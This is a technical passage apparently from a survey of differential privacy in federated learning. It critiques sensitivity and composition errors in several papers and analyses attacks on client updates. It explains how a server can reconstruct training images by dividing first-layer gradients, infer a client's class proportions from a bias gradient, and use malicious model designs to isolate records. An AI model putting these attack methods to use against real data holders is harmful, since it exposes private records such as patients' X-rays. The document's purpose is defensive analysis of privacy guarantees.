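A better defence is the penalty in step 2, which the derivation leaves out. If the loss is convex, the penalty makes the whole objective strongly convex, so the sensitivity is at most 2G/(λm) by the previous argument. Clipping preserves this bound because scaling vectors back to a ball never moves two of them further apart. The sensitivity therefore provably shrinks with m, but the bound depends on the strength of the penalty. In the absolute-loss example, with the global weight at zero, the minimiser moves by exactly 2/(λm), up to a maximum of 2C. This is larger than the 2C/m that Wei and colleagues use whenever λ is below 1/C. Their experiments train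 a network with a hidden layer of 256 units, whose loss isn't convex, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

For a single upload with ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, the rule in step 4 gives North σ = 0.00097C if Δ = 2C/m, but 9.7C, or 10,000 times as much, if Δ = 2C. If one X-ray could move the weights by 2C, the smaller noise would correspond to μ ≈ 2,070, which is practically no protection. A real network's weights may well move much less than that when one X-ray changes, but without a proof of how much less, the stated ε has no basis. Correcting this error does not correct the separate error of using the classical rule at ε = 50.

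### The published correction

In *Comment on 'Federated Learning with Differential Privacy'* (*IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*), Rajkumar, Goswami and colleagues (2022) showed that some of the original paper's derivations are invalid and that the resulting bounds don't hold for all loss functions. They derived the best possible bound on a client's sensitivity that holds for every loss function, and revised the noise levels before and after averaging to match.

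Clipped weights are at most 2C apart, and the counterexample with absolute loss reaches that distance. The smallest bound Δ that is safe for every loss is therefore 2C, however large the archive is.

Later papers still used the old value. Talaei and Izadi (2024), in *Comments on "Federated Learning with Differential Privacy"*, corrected the original paper's convergence theorem but kept its sensitivity of 2C/(mN) for the averaged model. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (2024) repeats 2C/m for clipped local weights, and its proof also uses the minimiser of the average loss.

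*Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) repeats both the false equality and the value 2C/m. In its algorithm, a client takes one gradient step on its whole dataset rather than minimising its loss, then clips the resulting weights and adds noise. If no record's gradient is longer than G, replacing one record moves the weights by at most 2ηG/m, which does shrink with m. But clipping the weights doesn't limit the length of the gradients. Clipping each record's gradient before the step would make the guarantee valid, with Δ = 2ηC/m, where C is now the gradient threshold.

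### Dividing by the batch size twice

A coding error can also make the sensitivity wrong. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) examined Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD with public code. The variant's developers reported a digit classifier with 98.9% accuracy at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10^-5, about 30 times better than the previous state of the art.

The researchers tested the claim with an attack. They trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image with a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They guessed that a model had been trained on the extra image if its loss on that image was below 2.64. This guess was right for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrong for 174 of those trained without it, a ratio far too high for the claimed ε of 0.21. After allowing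 for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. A better attack might have raised this lower limit. They said 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claimed value with 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor.

The cause was a division by the batch size in the wrong place. Backpropagation Clipping clips the inputs to each layer to length C₁ and the error signal that travels back through the layer to length C₂, rather than clipping an example's finished gradient. Each example's gradient for that layer is therefore at most C₁C₂ long. The loss in the code was already an average over the batch, so the error signals had been divided by the batch size of 4,096 before the code clipped them to C₂. One example could therefore still change the batch gradient by up to C₁C₂. The developers had set the sensitivity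 to C₁C₂/4,096, as if the division came after clipping, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. They accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. With the correct noise, accuracy dropped significantly.

Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. They recommend a simple check based on the triangle inequality. If one example can change the batch gradient by at most s, a gradient built from B examples can be at most B·s long. In the faulty code, s was supposed to be C₁C₂/B, so no batch gradient should have been longer than C₁C₂, but some were.

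The check catches only some errors, and it would have missed the one in NbAFL. If one record could move the weights by at most 2C/m, then replacing all m records one after another could move them by at most 2C. Clipped weights always stay within that limit, so they pass the check even when the 2C/m bound is wrong. In the absolute-loss example, the weight doesn't change for most of the replacements, then moves the full 2C in the single replacement that changes the majority.

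### Noise scaled to an estimate

Some schemes have a valid bound but don't use it. In *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation*, Khan, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 33 million weights to outline brain tumours in MRI scans of 1,251 patients from 33 institutions. Six institutions took part in each of 20 rounds. Their method, DP-SimAgg, relies on a trusted server and is meant to hide one whole institution's contribution.

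The server processes the network one tensor at a time, where a tensor is a block of weights such as those of one layer. It clips each institution's tensor to a length of at most C = 100, then takes a weighted average that gives more weight to tensors close to the plain mean. One institution can therefore change the average both through its own tensor and through the averaging weights of the others. Khan and colleagues prove that these effects together move the average by at most 4C. But any weighted average of tensors no longer than C is itself no longer than C, so two such averages can differ by at most 2C, which is a tighter bound.

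DP-SimAgg uses neither bound. In each round, the server replaces the first institution's tensor with an artificial one, recomputes the average with the same averaging weights, and uses the distance between the two averages as Δ. The paper's text describes the artificial tensor as bounded by C and the resulting estimate as substantially tighter than 4C. The pseudocode instead sets every entry to C, which would make the length of a tensor with n entries √n times the bound. With six equal averaging weights and an artificial tensor of length C, the estimate can't exceed 2C/6, or C/3.

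This estimate is not an upper bound on the sensitivity, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. It is based on one replacement for one institution, while the definition requires the worst replacement for any of them, and it ignores the change in the averaging weights. If the first institution's tensor resembled the artificial one, the estimate would be close to zero and the server would add almost no noise. If the true sensitivity were 2C and the estimate C/3, μ would be six times its intended value, and the actual ε for a round with a stated ε of 1 would be about 5.6.

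The noise level can reveal information because the server computes it from the private tensors. A recipient of a tensor with a million entries can estimate the noise's standard deviation σ to within about 0.07%, provided the noise is much larger than the weights. If replacing one institution changed σ by even 1%, the recipient could tell the two cases apart almost with certainty. A fixed bound for Δ avoids this problem because σ is then the same in both cases.

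Khan and colleagues measured accuracy by the Dice score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well two outlines overlap. They calculated the noise from ε = 1 or ε = 10 for each round, with δ = 10^-5.

| Tumour label in the results | No noise | ε = 10 per round | ε = 1 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.687 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.796 | 0.527 |

The scores at ε = 10 are hard to reconcile with the described noise. Suppose the first institution's tensor has 100,000 entries and a length of 10, so a typical entry is about 0.03. Replacing it with a tensor of length 100 moves the average by at least 15, and the classical rule then gives σ = 7.3, about 230 times the size of a typical entry. A network with this much noise in every layer could hardly match one without noise. Khan and colleagues state their total budget only "for the monitored weight tensor". A guarantee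 for the whole network would require adding up the privacy losses of all the tensors in its 95 layers.

The stated guarantee depends on an "assumed sensitivity bound". Nobody has proved that bound, so ε = 1 does not limit what a recipient can infer about an institution. The noise may still stop particular attacks, but only tests of those attacks can show this, and a better attack might succeed where they fail. The server could get a real guarantee at ε = 1 per round by using the proven sensitivity bound, Δ = 2C = 200, but the classical rule would then require noise with σ = 968 on every entry of a tensor. Clipping updates instead of whole weights would allow a much smaller C and reduce the noise in proportion.

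## How the privacy loss adds up over rounds

If North takes part in 100 rounds, the server receives 100 noisy models computed from the same X-rays. Fresh noise protects each model, but the server can combine them. In the simplest case, North's weights before noise are the same in every round. Averaging T messages then reduces the noise from σ to σ/√T, which reveals as much as sending the weights once with that smaller noise. In real training the weights change between rounds, but the server can still look for signs of an X-ray in each message and pool the evidence. A composition rule gives an upper bound on how much all the messages reveal together.

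### Three ways to add up the loss

The oldest rule adds up the ε values and the δ values of all the rounds. With σ = 3.73Δ, one round has ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, so 100 rounds have a total ε of 100 and a total δ of 0.001. To keep the total δ at 10^-5, North has to count each round at δ = 10^-7, which raises the total ε to 127.

This linear rule holds for any mechanism, but it treats every round as if North had drawn an unusually revealing message. At this noise level μ = 0.268, so the privacy loss of one message has mean μ²/2 = 0.036 and standard deviation 0.268. A loss of 1 is 3.6 standard deviations above that mean. Over 100 rounds, the summed loss has mean 3.6 and standard deviation 2.7, so the linear rule's total of 100 is 36 standard deviations above the mean.

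Rényi accounting uses more of this information. For each order α above 1, it measures how far apart the message distributions P and Q of the two worlds are by

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln ∫ P^α Q^(1−α).

For one Gaussian release, the Rényi divergence of order α is αμ²/2, and the values for successive rounds add up. Only the conversion back to ε loses precision. *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning through Local Training* (Bastianello, Liu and Johansson, 2024) uses the standard conversion, which adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) to the Rényi total. North can choose the α that gives the smallest ε. For 100 rounds, that α is 2.79 and ε is 10.0 + 6.4, or about 16.5.

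Gaussian differential privacy avoids this loss. Each round amounts to one normal variable that shifts by at most μ, so T rounds together give the server a point in T dimensions that shifts by at most μ√T. Rotating the axes turns this into one normal variable with that shift, so T equal releases have a total of exactly μ√T in the worst case. Unequal releases total √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²). The rule also holds when each round of training starts from the noisy models of earlier rounds, as it does in federated learning.

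For 100 rounds the total is μ = 2.68, or ε = 14.4. The table compares the three rules for σ = 3.73Δ. The last two columns use δ = 10^-5.

| Rounds | Linear | Rényi | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε = 1, δ = 10^-5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10 | ε = 10, δ = 10^-4 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | ε = 100, δ = 0.001 | 16.5 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | ε = 1,000, δ = 0.01 | 77 | 71 |

All three columns describe the same messages, so a better rule does not make the messages safer. After 100 rounds, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate may find the X-ray up to 64% of the time, compared with 2% after one round.

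Software usually applies one of the tighter rules, even where a paper quotes the linear one. *Federated Learning Architecture* (Karatas, Ertug and colleagues, 2026) gives the linear sum as the composition rule, but the privacy software used in the study calculated ε = 0.1094 after one round on a bank marketing dataset and 0.3566 after ten. ε grew by a factor of 3.3, close to √10, whereas linear addition would have given 1.094.

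### The noise a fixed budget requires

Organisations usually fix the total budget first and then calculate the noise needed to meet it. Since the total is √T · Δ/σ, North has to increase σ in proportion to √T. A total of ε = 1 at δ = 10^-5 requires σ = 37.3Δ in each of 100 rounds. Each message on its own then has ε ≈ 0.08.

Under linear accounting, North would give each round ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^-7. Even with the exact calibration, this takes σ = 362Δ, almost ten times as much noise, and the noise needed grows roughly in proportion to T. Wei and colleagues' scheme, described above, also uses linear accounting, multiplying σ by the number of uploads an outsider may see. For 25 uploads it multiplies σ by 25, when 5 would have been enough.

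The choice of rule also determines when training must stop. With σ = 3.73Δ and a total budget of ε = 10, Gaussian accounting allows 55 rounds, while linear accounting allows ten. More rounds help only if they improve the model more than the extra noise harms it. These round limits assume that the noise is independent in every round, and correlated noise needs a different calculation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme with both growth rates in *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning*. Clients send a noisy average feature vector for each class instead of weights, with a total budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5 for all 20 rounds. The scheme allocates nine tenths of ε to Gaussian noise on the averages, where privacy loss grows as √T over T rounds. It uses the rest to choose the most informative features with Laplace noise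 at δ = 0, where privacy loss grows linearly.

This second part benefits very little from its share of the privacy budget. The client scores 512 features from 0 to 0.1 and keeps the best 103. With ε = 0.1 spread over 20 rounds, the paper's formula requires Laplace noise with a scale of 4,120 on each score, about 41,000 times the range of the scores, so the choice of features is practically random. Even a single round would need a scale of 206, which is also far too large.

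### When random sampling reduces the loss

Training rarely uses all the data at every step, and a record that a step leaves out cannot affect it. Suppose each X-ray enters a step independently with probability q, and the step is (ε, δ)-private for the X-rays that enter it. Let P₀ be the probability of some set of outputs without a given X-ray, and P₁ its probability when the step uses that X-ray. With the X-ray in the archive, the probability is (1 − q)P₀ + qP₁. Since P₁ is at most e^ε · P₀ + δ, the step has the smaller parameters

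ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

With ε = 1 and a sampling rate of q = 0.01, ε′ is 0.017. This reduction, called amplification by sampling, makes long runs of DP-SGD practical.

The bank experiment shows how much it matters. Each of three clients had about 3,000 records, drew batches of 16 and used a noise multiplier of 5. Five passes over the data took about 940 steps per round. Without amplification, each step would have μ = 1/5, for a total of 6.1 after one round and 19 after ten. With it, the total for K steps is approximately

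μ ≈ q · √(K · (e^(1/z²) − 1)),

where z is the noise multiplier. This gives 0.033 after one round and 0.10 after ten. The second value corresponds to ε ≈ 0.36, in line with the reported 0.3566.

When Karatas and colleagues split the same data among ten clients, ε after ten rounds rose to 0.6785. It rose because the batch size was fixed at 16, and a batch of that size is more likely to include any given record when the dataset is smaller. The formula predicts an increase by a factor of √(10/3), or 1.8, and the reported factor is 1.9. Karatas and colleagues attribute the increase to smaller datasets needing more noise, but their noise multiplier was 5 throughout.

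Sampling amplifies privacy only against someone who doesn't know what was sampled. The server doesn't know which X-rays North drew for a batch, so sampling inside the hospital reduces the privacy loss with respect to the server. If the server also picks a random subset of hospitals for each round, this gives no second reduction, because the server knows which hospitals it picked. When North's message arrives, the probability that North took part is 1, so the formula leaves the message's privacy loss unchanged. The same is true for an eavesdropper who can see who is sending data.

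Client sampling can still protect against someone who sees only the averaged models and cannot find out who took part. It therefore strengthens the guarantee for the global model, but not the one for a client's message. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025) gives a per-round guarantee for each client "before amplification" and a separate central guarantee for the global model. The selection must also be random. The formula doesn't apply if phones join whenever they are charging, because their owners' habits then determine who takes part.

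### Counting each client's own rounds

Even without amplification, a client that takes part less often reveals less. If North sends a model in 30 of 100 rounds, its total is μ√30 = 1.47, or ε = 6.9 instead of 14.4. If it joins 60 rounds while the accounting assumes 30, the true total is 2.08 and the stated guarantee is false. Each hospital therefore needs its own privacy accounting. If each record belongs to only one archive, the hospitals' totals are not added together. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* defines its federated guarantee this way, by changing one client's data while the others' stay fixed.

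Behnia, Birrell and colleagues (2025), in *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage*, developed L-RDP, which accounts for the privacy loss of clients that join and leave training. They treat the N updates that one client has sent as a single release. The models the client receives depend on its data only through its own earlier updates, so the analysis can bound the Rényi loss of each update for the worst possible incoming model and add up the N bounds. The result holds even if the server sends manipulated models, as long as it has no other access to the client's data. The recipient of the updates may know which clients took part in each round, so only the sampling of records within a client reduces the loss.

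L-RDP also fixes the size of each batch. Standard accountants assume that each record enters a batch independently. Sampling this way makes the batch size vary and can exhaust a client's memory. With 30,000 images per client and a batch size of 128, L-RDP used a constant 14 GB of memory, while the standard methods needed up to 46 GB.

Batches of fixed size need about twice as much noise for the same ε, because an added record pushes another one out and the clipped sum can change by 2C instead of C. In tests with ten clients, the extra noise reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy at ε = 6 was 82.3% with L-RDP and 84.1% with the standard accountants. At ε = 10 the gap was 0.6 percentage points.

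### Can the loss stop growing?

Under the composition rules, constant noise gives less protection as training continues. Some analyses conclude instead that the privacy loss levels off, but they assume that the observer sees only the final model.

To see why this assumption helps, suppose North clips its weights to length C before adding noise, and an observer sees only its last upload. The clipped vectors in the two worlds are at most 2C apart whatever happened earlier, so μ is at most 2C/σ however many rounds there are. This limit doesn't apply to the server, because it saw the other uploads too.

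Bastianello and colleagues prove a sharper limit for strongly convex losses. In their algorithm, Fed-PLT, each client adds noise with variance 2ητ² at every local step of size η. If replacing one record changes a client's gradient by at most S/m and the loss has curvature of at least λ, then after T rounds of K steps the Rényi loss is at most

α · S² / (λτ²m²) · (1 − e^(−ληKT/2)).

The bracket never exceeds 1. Strong convexity brings the two runs closer together at every step, so differences introduced in early steps shrink, and new noise masks what remains of them.

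Bastianello and colleagues' guarantee covers only "the disclosed final model". Their server sees much more than that, because it receives a vector from every client in every round and can calculate the client's current model from two successive vectors. Plain composition does cover what the server sees, and gives a Rényi loss of α · S²ηKT/(4τ²m²). This bound is smaller than the guarantee's convergent bound until KT reaches about 3.2/(λη). With λ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and ten steps per round, that takes about 320 rounds.

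Neural networks are not convex, so the more ambitious claim is that of *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, by Sun, Shen, Tao and a fourth author in its published version. It assumes only smooth losses and clipped gradients. The paper sets aside the uploads, whose protection it calls "straightforward", and asks what the final global model reveals. Let γ be the most that changed data can move the average in one round, s the standard deviation of the noise in that average, and ρ the factor by which a round of training can stretch an existing gap. For a constant step size, the theorem gives

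μ ≤ (γ/s) · √( (ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1) · (ρ^T − 1)/(ρ^T + 1) ),

which levels off as T grows. Plain composition gives (γ/s) · √T.

This formula matches a minimum privacy loss that its proof does not permit. The proof connects the two runs by an intermediate sequence of models that closes a fraction of the gap in each round, which adds to the privacy loss. That fraction must lie between 0 and 1, but the formula's minimum needs a fraction above 1. When ρ is above 1, the gap keeps growing, so closing it later never lowers the privacy loss. The lowest loss with permitted fractions is therefore that of plain composition.

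A two-round example with ρ = 2 and γ = s = 1 shows that the error affects the result. The formula allows μ² to be at most 1.8. The example model has two weights, and changing one record moves the first weight by 1 in round one. Round two doubles the first weight and erases the second, and the changed record then moves them by 0.5 and 0.87. In the final model, the change has shifted the weights by 2.5 and 0.87, and their noise has variances 5 and 1. This gives μ² = 2.5²/5 + 0.87² ≈ 2, the same value as plain composition, even though the observer saw only the final model. The paper's bounds for step sizes that restart in every round, and for a variant with a penalty on distance from the global model, have the same form and the same problem.

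Its other two bounds are sound and rest on a simpler argument. If the step size in round t is proportional to 1/t, the sensitivity shrinks at the same rate, and the squared losses add up to a fixed multiple of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that stays below 2. This argument uses ordinary composition, so the bounds also hold against someone who sees every global model. Against a server that sees each client's own upload, the limit on μ is larger by a factor of √N. But by round 100 an update can be at most a hundredth as long as in the first round, while the noise stays the same size.

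The paper also tests its claim by attacking intercepted parameters to identify ten target clients among 100. Without noise, the success rate reached 100% by round 600. With σ = 0.01 it rose from 40% at round 200 to 70% at round 1,000, and with σ = 0.1 it stayed between 20% and 40%. With only ten targets, each client identified adds ten percentage points. A plateau in one attack doesn't rule out a better attack. For a recipient of every round's model, μ√T remains the figure to use when the noise and sensitivity are constant.

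### How to read a published ε

A reported ε may cover one local step, one round or the whole of training. *Personalized and Multi-View Representation for Federated Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) proves its guarantee for "each local step", so the privacy loss adds up over 100 steps for a client that takes five steps in each of 20 rounds. Khan and colleagues' tumour study and Wang and colleagues' work both use 20 rounds and include a setting of ε = 1 with δ = 10^-5. This ε covers all 20 rounds in Wang and colleagues' work but only one round in the tumour study. An institution that took part in every round of the tumour study would reach a total of ε = 5.4, even with a valid sensitivity and exactly calibrated noise.

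| Source | Stated ε | What it covers | Protected unit | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | All 20 rounds | One record | 10^-5 |
| Khan and colleagues | 1 or 10 | One round | One institution | 10^-5 |
| Karatas and colleagues, three clients, bank data | 0.3566 | All ten rounds | One record | 10^-5 |
| Wei and colleagues | 50, 60 or 100 | The uploads an outsider may see | One record | 0.01 |

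The protected unit can matter more than the size of the privacy budget, because a guarantee for single records weakens for groups of records. The label "local" doesn't identify the unit. Wang and colleagues, for example, use it for a guarantee about single records.

An ε also means little without its δ. With δ = 0.01, the value used in Wei and colleagues' experiments, a procedure could publish about 100 of North's 10,000 X-rays unaltered and still satisfy the definition.

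A larger δ also gives a smaller ε for the same noise. At δ = 0.01, one release needs σ = 1.88Δ for ε = 1, about half the noise required at δ = 10^-5. The same release has ε = 2.1 at δ = 10^-5. A release with ε = 1 at δ = 0.02 has ε = 2.5 at δ = 10^-5. To compare two papers, a reader can convert each result to μ, multiply by the square root of the number of releases if the stated ε covers only one, and find ε at a common δ.

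## What a recipient can still infer from noisy weights

A small ε limits everything a recipient can infer about any one record, but authors often report budgets of 8, 10 or 50. Whether such a budget protects anyone depends on what the recipient wants to learn and what they already know.

### Attacks on weights without noise

In membership inference, a recipient tries to decide whether a given record was in a model's training data. Training lowers a network's error on the records it uses, so the server can run a patient's X-ray through North's weights and compare the loss with the losses of X-rays that North never had. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training also concentrates the examples it uses in dense regions of the hidden layers' outputs, usually more strongly in deeper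 layers. North's update offers more direct evidence, because the server can compute the gradient the X-ray would have produced and check how far the update moved the weights in the opposite direction.

Without noise, this kind of evidence can be conclusive. In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023), Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million weights and added 1,000 artificial clients, each of which sent its own random vector as an update. An observer of all the averaged updates could perfectly separate these vectors from 1,000 random vectors that nobody had sent. Real clients are harder to identify because their updates resemble one another. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) describes an attack on language models that extracts more private data by tracking the global model through training.

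Property inference targets a fact about a client's data, such as the share of North's X-rays that show pneumonia. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) lists such attribute leaks among the known privacy risks of client updates. In a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient coordinate for the bias of the pneumonia output equals the average predicted probability of pneumonia minus the true share. If the current model predicts 0.30 on average and this coordinate is −0.12, then 42% of North's images show pneumonia. The server doesn't have North's images, but it can estimate the average prediction by running the model on similar X-rays.

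The simplest reconstruction attack needs only a division. Suppose the network's first layer is fully connected, so that neuron i computes W_i · x + b_i from the image x. By the chain rule, the gradient for W_i is the gradient for b_i multiplied by x. Dividing one by the other gives the image:

x = (∂L/∂W_i) / (∂L/∂b_i)

For a batch, the same division gives a weighted average of all the images that activate the neuron, and the server has to separate the individual images. Other attacks start from random images and adjust them until their gradient matches the client's.

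In *Cutting Through Privacy*, Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) review attacks by honest-but-curious servers and by malicious ones. Honest-but-curious servers have recovered batches exactly only up to about 25 records, and their reconstructions of large batches are mostly noisy. A malicious server can do much better because it can choose weights that isolate each record's contribution in turn. Diana and colleagues' own attack recovered batches of up to 4,096 records exactly, but it needs many rounds, and the client must compute a single gradient on its full dataset in each round.

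Federated averaging makes these attacks harder. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) notes that the update equals the gradient times −η after one plain local step, but not after several. The update is then a sum of gradients computed at successive weights, and the server sees only the starting and final weights. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that an attack built for one step therefore fits the update worse as the number of steps grows. Newer attacks approximate the hidden steps. *NL-SME* (2025) matches the update with gradients at two sets of weights instead of replaying the local training, and it improved reconstructions of handwritten characters and small photographs.

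The division attack can still work after many local steps. Training doesn't change the first layer's input x, so each plain gradient step changes W_i by a multiple of x and b_i by the same factor. If only one image ever activates neuron i, dividing the total change in W_i by the total change in b_i still returns that image exactly. In ordinary training, many images activate each neuron, so the division returns a blurred mix of them.

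### Limits on a membership attacker

Noise limits all of these attacks when they target a single record. Call the probability that the server's detector raises an alarm the true positive rate (TPR) if the X-ray is in the archive and the false positive rate (FPR) if it isn't. The definition of differential privacy then gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also holds with the two worlds exchanged. Applied to the messages that raise no alarm, it gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, or

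TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ)/e^ε.

The smaller of the two limits applies. The table gives that limit for δ = 10^-5, along with the exact limit for Gaussian noise that just meets each budget.

| ε | μ | Any mechanism, FPR 0.1% | Any mechanism, FPR 1% | Gaussian noise, FPR 0.1% | Gaussian noise, FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 0.24% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 5.5% | 55% | 1.5% | 8.1% |
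| 10 | 2.0 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 14% | 37% |

At ε = 10, the general definition of differential privacy allows near-certain detection of a patient in the archive with hardly any false alarms. Gaussian noise with the same budget doesn't allow this, because it rarely produces a very revealing message. Even so, a detector that finds 37% of the patients in the archive and wrongly flags 1% of the others is a serious attack.

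If δ is negligible, a message can raise the odds a recipient assigns to the X-ray having been in the archive by at most the same factor, e^ε. Andrew and colleagues mention ε = 5, at which a 10% probability can rise to 94%. At ε = 1, it can rise only to 23%.

These limits hold even if the server tampers with the model, provided that the client runs its own clipping and noise. Tampering can bring an attack closer to them. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, study a malicious server that sets up one neuron to respond only to inputs very close to a target. A non-zero gradient there indicates that the client has the target. The clients in this study randomise their data or image features rather than their weights. If a record can take k values, a client has m records and P is the probability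 that the randomisation moves a record away from its true value, the attack achieves

TPR − FPR ≥ 1 − P · (m + k − 1)/(k − 1).

Randomised response keeps the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1). With k = 1,001 and m = 100, P is 4.3% at ε = 10, and the difference is at least 95 percentage points. At ε = 4, P is 95%, and the formula no longer guarantees the attacker anything.

### Limits on reconstruction

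Membership inference is a yes-or-no question, so a coin toss is right half the time. Reconstruction usually starts from a much worse position. Suppose the server knows every record in North's archive except one, and has k equally likely candidates for it. For each candidate, the probability of guessing it correctly is at most e^ε times the probability of making the same guess when the record is absent, plus δ. In the world without the record, the probabilities of the k guesses add up to at most 1. Averaging over the candidates therefore gives

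Pr[correct guess] ≤ e^ε/k + δ.

For Gaussian noise, the same argument gives the tighter limit Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/k) + μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With δ = 10^-5, the limits are as follows.

| ε | 2 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.24% | 0.0004% |
| 4 | 82% | 1.5% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 98% | 14% | 0.3% |

If an attacker needs only an approximate copy, 1/k becomes the probability that the best guess made without the message would be close enough. For a detailed X-ray of an unknown patient, this probability is tiny, so even ε = 10 leaves little chance of a faithful copy. If the server already has ten plausible images and only needs to pick the right one, its chance of success at ε = 10 is at most 76%.

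The limit applies to a record chosen in advance. At ε = 10, a server that tries to reconstruct all 10,000 of North's records, with a million candidates for each, could succeed on up to about 30 of them on average.

Two mechanisms with the same ε can differ in how well they resist reconstruction. Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, compared Gaussian noise with von Mises–Fisher noise, which randomly rotates a gradient but keeps its length. At equal Rényi privacy, Gaussian noise gave better accuracy and von Mises–Fisher noise gave better protection against reconstruction. They propose measuring that protection by Bayes' capacity, the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the chance of guessing a secret in one try.

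A single secret number shows how ε and Bayes' capacity can differ. Suppose the number lies in an interval of length 2σ and is shared with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The two ends of the interval are then μ = 2 apart, which corresponds to ε = 10, but the Bayes' capacity is only 1 + 2/√(2π), or about 1.8. If the number has 1,000 equally likely values, an attacker's chance of guessing it rises from 0.1% to at most 0.18%. ε reflects how easily an attacker can tell the two ends apart, whereas most of the other values lie close together and are hard to distinguish. Weights have many dimensions, so the candidates can lie much further apart and the capacity can be much larger.

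### What record-level noise leaves visible

No amount of valid noise hides facts about the population, such as which shadows on the lung indicate pneumonia. Record-level noise also leaves facts about North as a whole exposed, including its pneumonia share. If North sends one gradient averaged over all 10,000 images, with each image's gradient clipped to length 1, the noise on each coordinate at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.00037. The coordinate that reveals the share was −0.12, so the server can read the share to within about 0.04 percentage points if clipping has not distorted it. A guarantee for single patients allows this because adding or removing one patient changes the share by only about 0.01 percentage points. To hide the share, North would need client-level noise, which has a standard deviation of 3.73 with Δ = 1, about 31 times the signal.

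The choice of neighbouring datasets leaves another gap in the guarantee. Whoever runs the server may already know that a patient is in the archive and want to know whether the X-ray's label is "pneumonia" or "healthy". The two possible datasets then differ by the replacement of one record, so at the noise level that gives ε = 1 for adding or removing a record, μ doubles to 0.54 and ε is about 2.2. For models trained on small photographs and on shopping data, *Beyond Membership* (2025) measured leakage above the ε proved for adding or removing a record.

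### A reconstruction at a stated ε of 10

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports recognisable reconstructions from clipped and noisy gradients at ε = 10. The attacker is a malicious server that designs the network and gives the victim a version with extra layers, which keep the images separate and remove their backgrounds. The attack needs only one round of gradients from the victim. It leaves other clients' training almost unchanged, so a drop in accuracy would not reveal it.

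The study measures reconstruction quality by mean squared error, peak signal-to-noise ratio (in decibels) and a structural similarity score from 0 to 1. For batches of 16 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, the attack reached 28.5 decibels and a similarity of 0.84. Random images scored 8.2 and 0.21, and none of the earlier attacks exceeded 12.2 decibels. The scores compare the reconstructions with copies of the photographs whose backgrounds the network had already blacked out, so they don't measure recovery of the full image. Some reconstructions showed nothing recognisable, and quality fell with larger batches and smaller ε.

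These results don't contradict the limits on reconstruction, because the noise doesn't actually provide ε = 10. You and colleagues set σ = 2C/(mε), with C = 10 and m = 1,000 records, which gives σ = 0.002. The formula uses Wei and colleagues' sensitivity of 2C/m, but the client here clips the gradient of the whole batch, so the sensitivity Δ is 2C = 20. With that sensitivity, μ can be as high as 10,000. Guaranteeing ε = 10 at the study's δ of 0.01 requires σ = 7.0, which is 3,500 times as much noise.

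The difference matters because the signal falls between the two noise levels. Sixteen colour images of 224 by 224 pixels have 2.4 million values. If a gradient of length 10 is spread evenly over that many weights, each entry is about 0.006, which is three times the noise in the study but only about a thousandth of the noise that the guarantee requires.

The study therefore shows that noise set by a widely used formula can leave training images recognisable, but it doesn't contradict differential privacy or show how much a valid ε = 10 would reveal. A valid ε = 10 at δ = 0.01 would still permit a 70% detection rate with 1% false alarms, but an attacker with a million equally likely candidates could pick the right one at most 3% of the time.

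You and colleagues tested only gradients and left attacks on weights after several local steps to future work. The defences they discuss include checking the model for suspicious components and combining noise with secure aggregation, which they consider resource-intensive.

### Auditing with planted records

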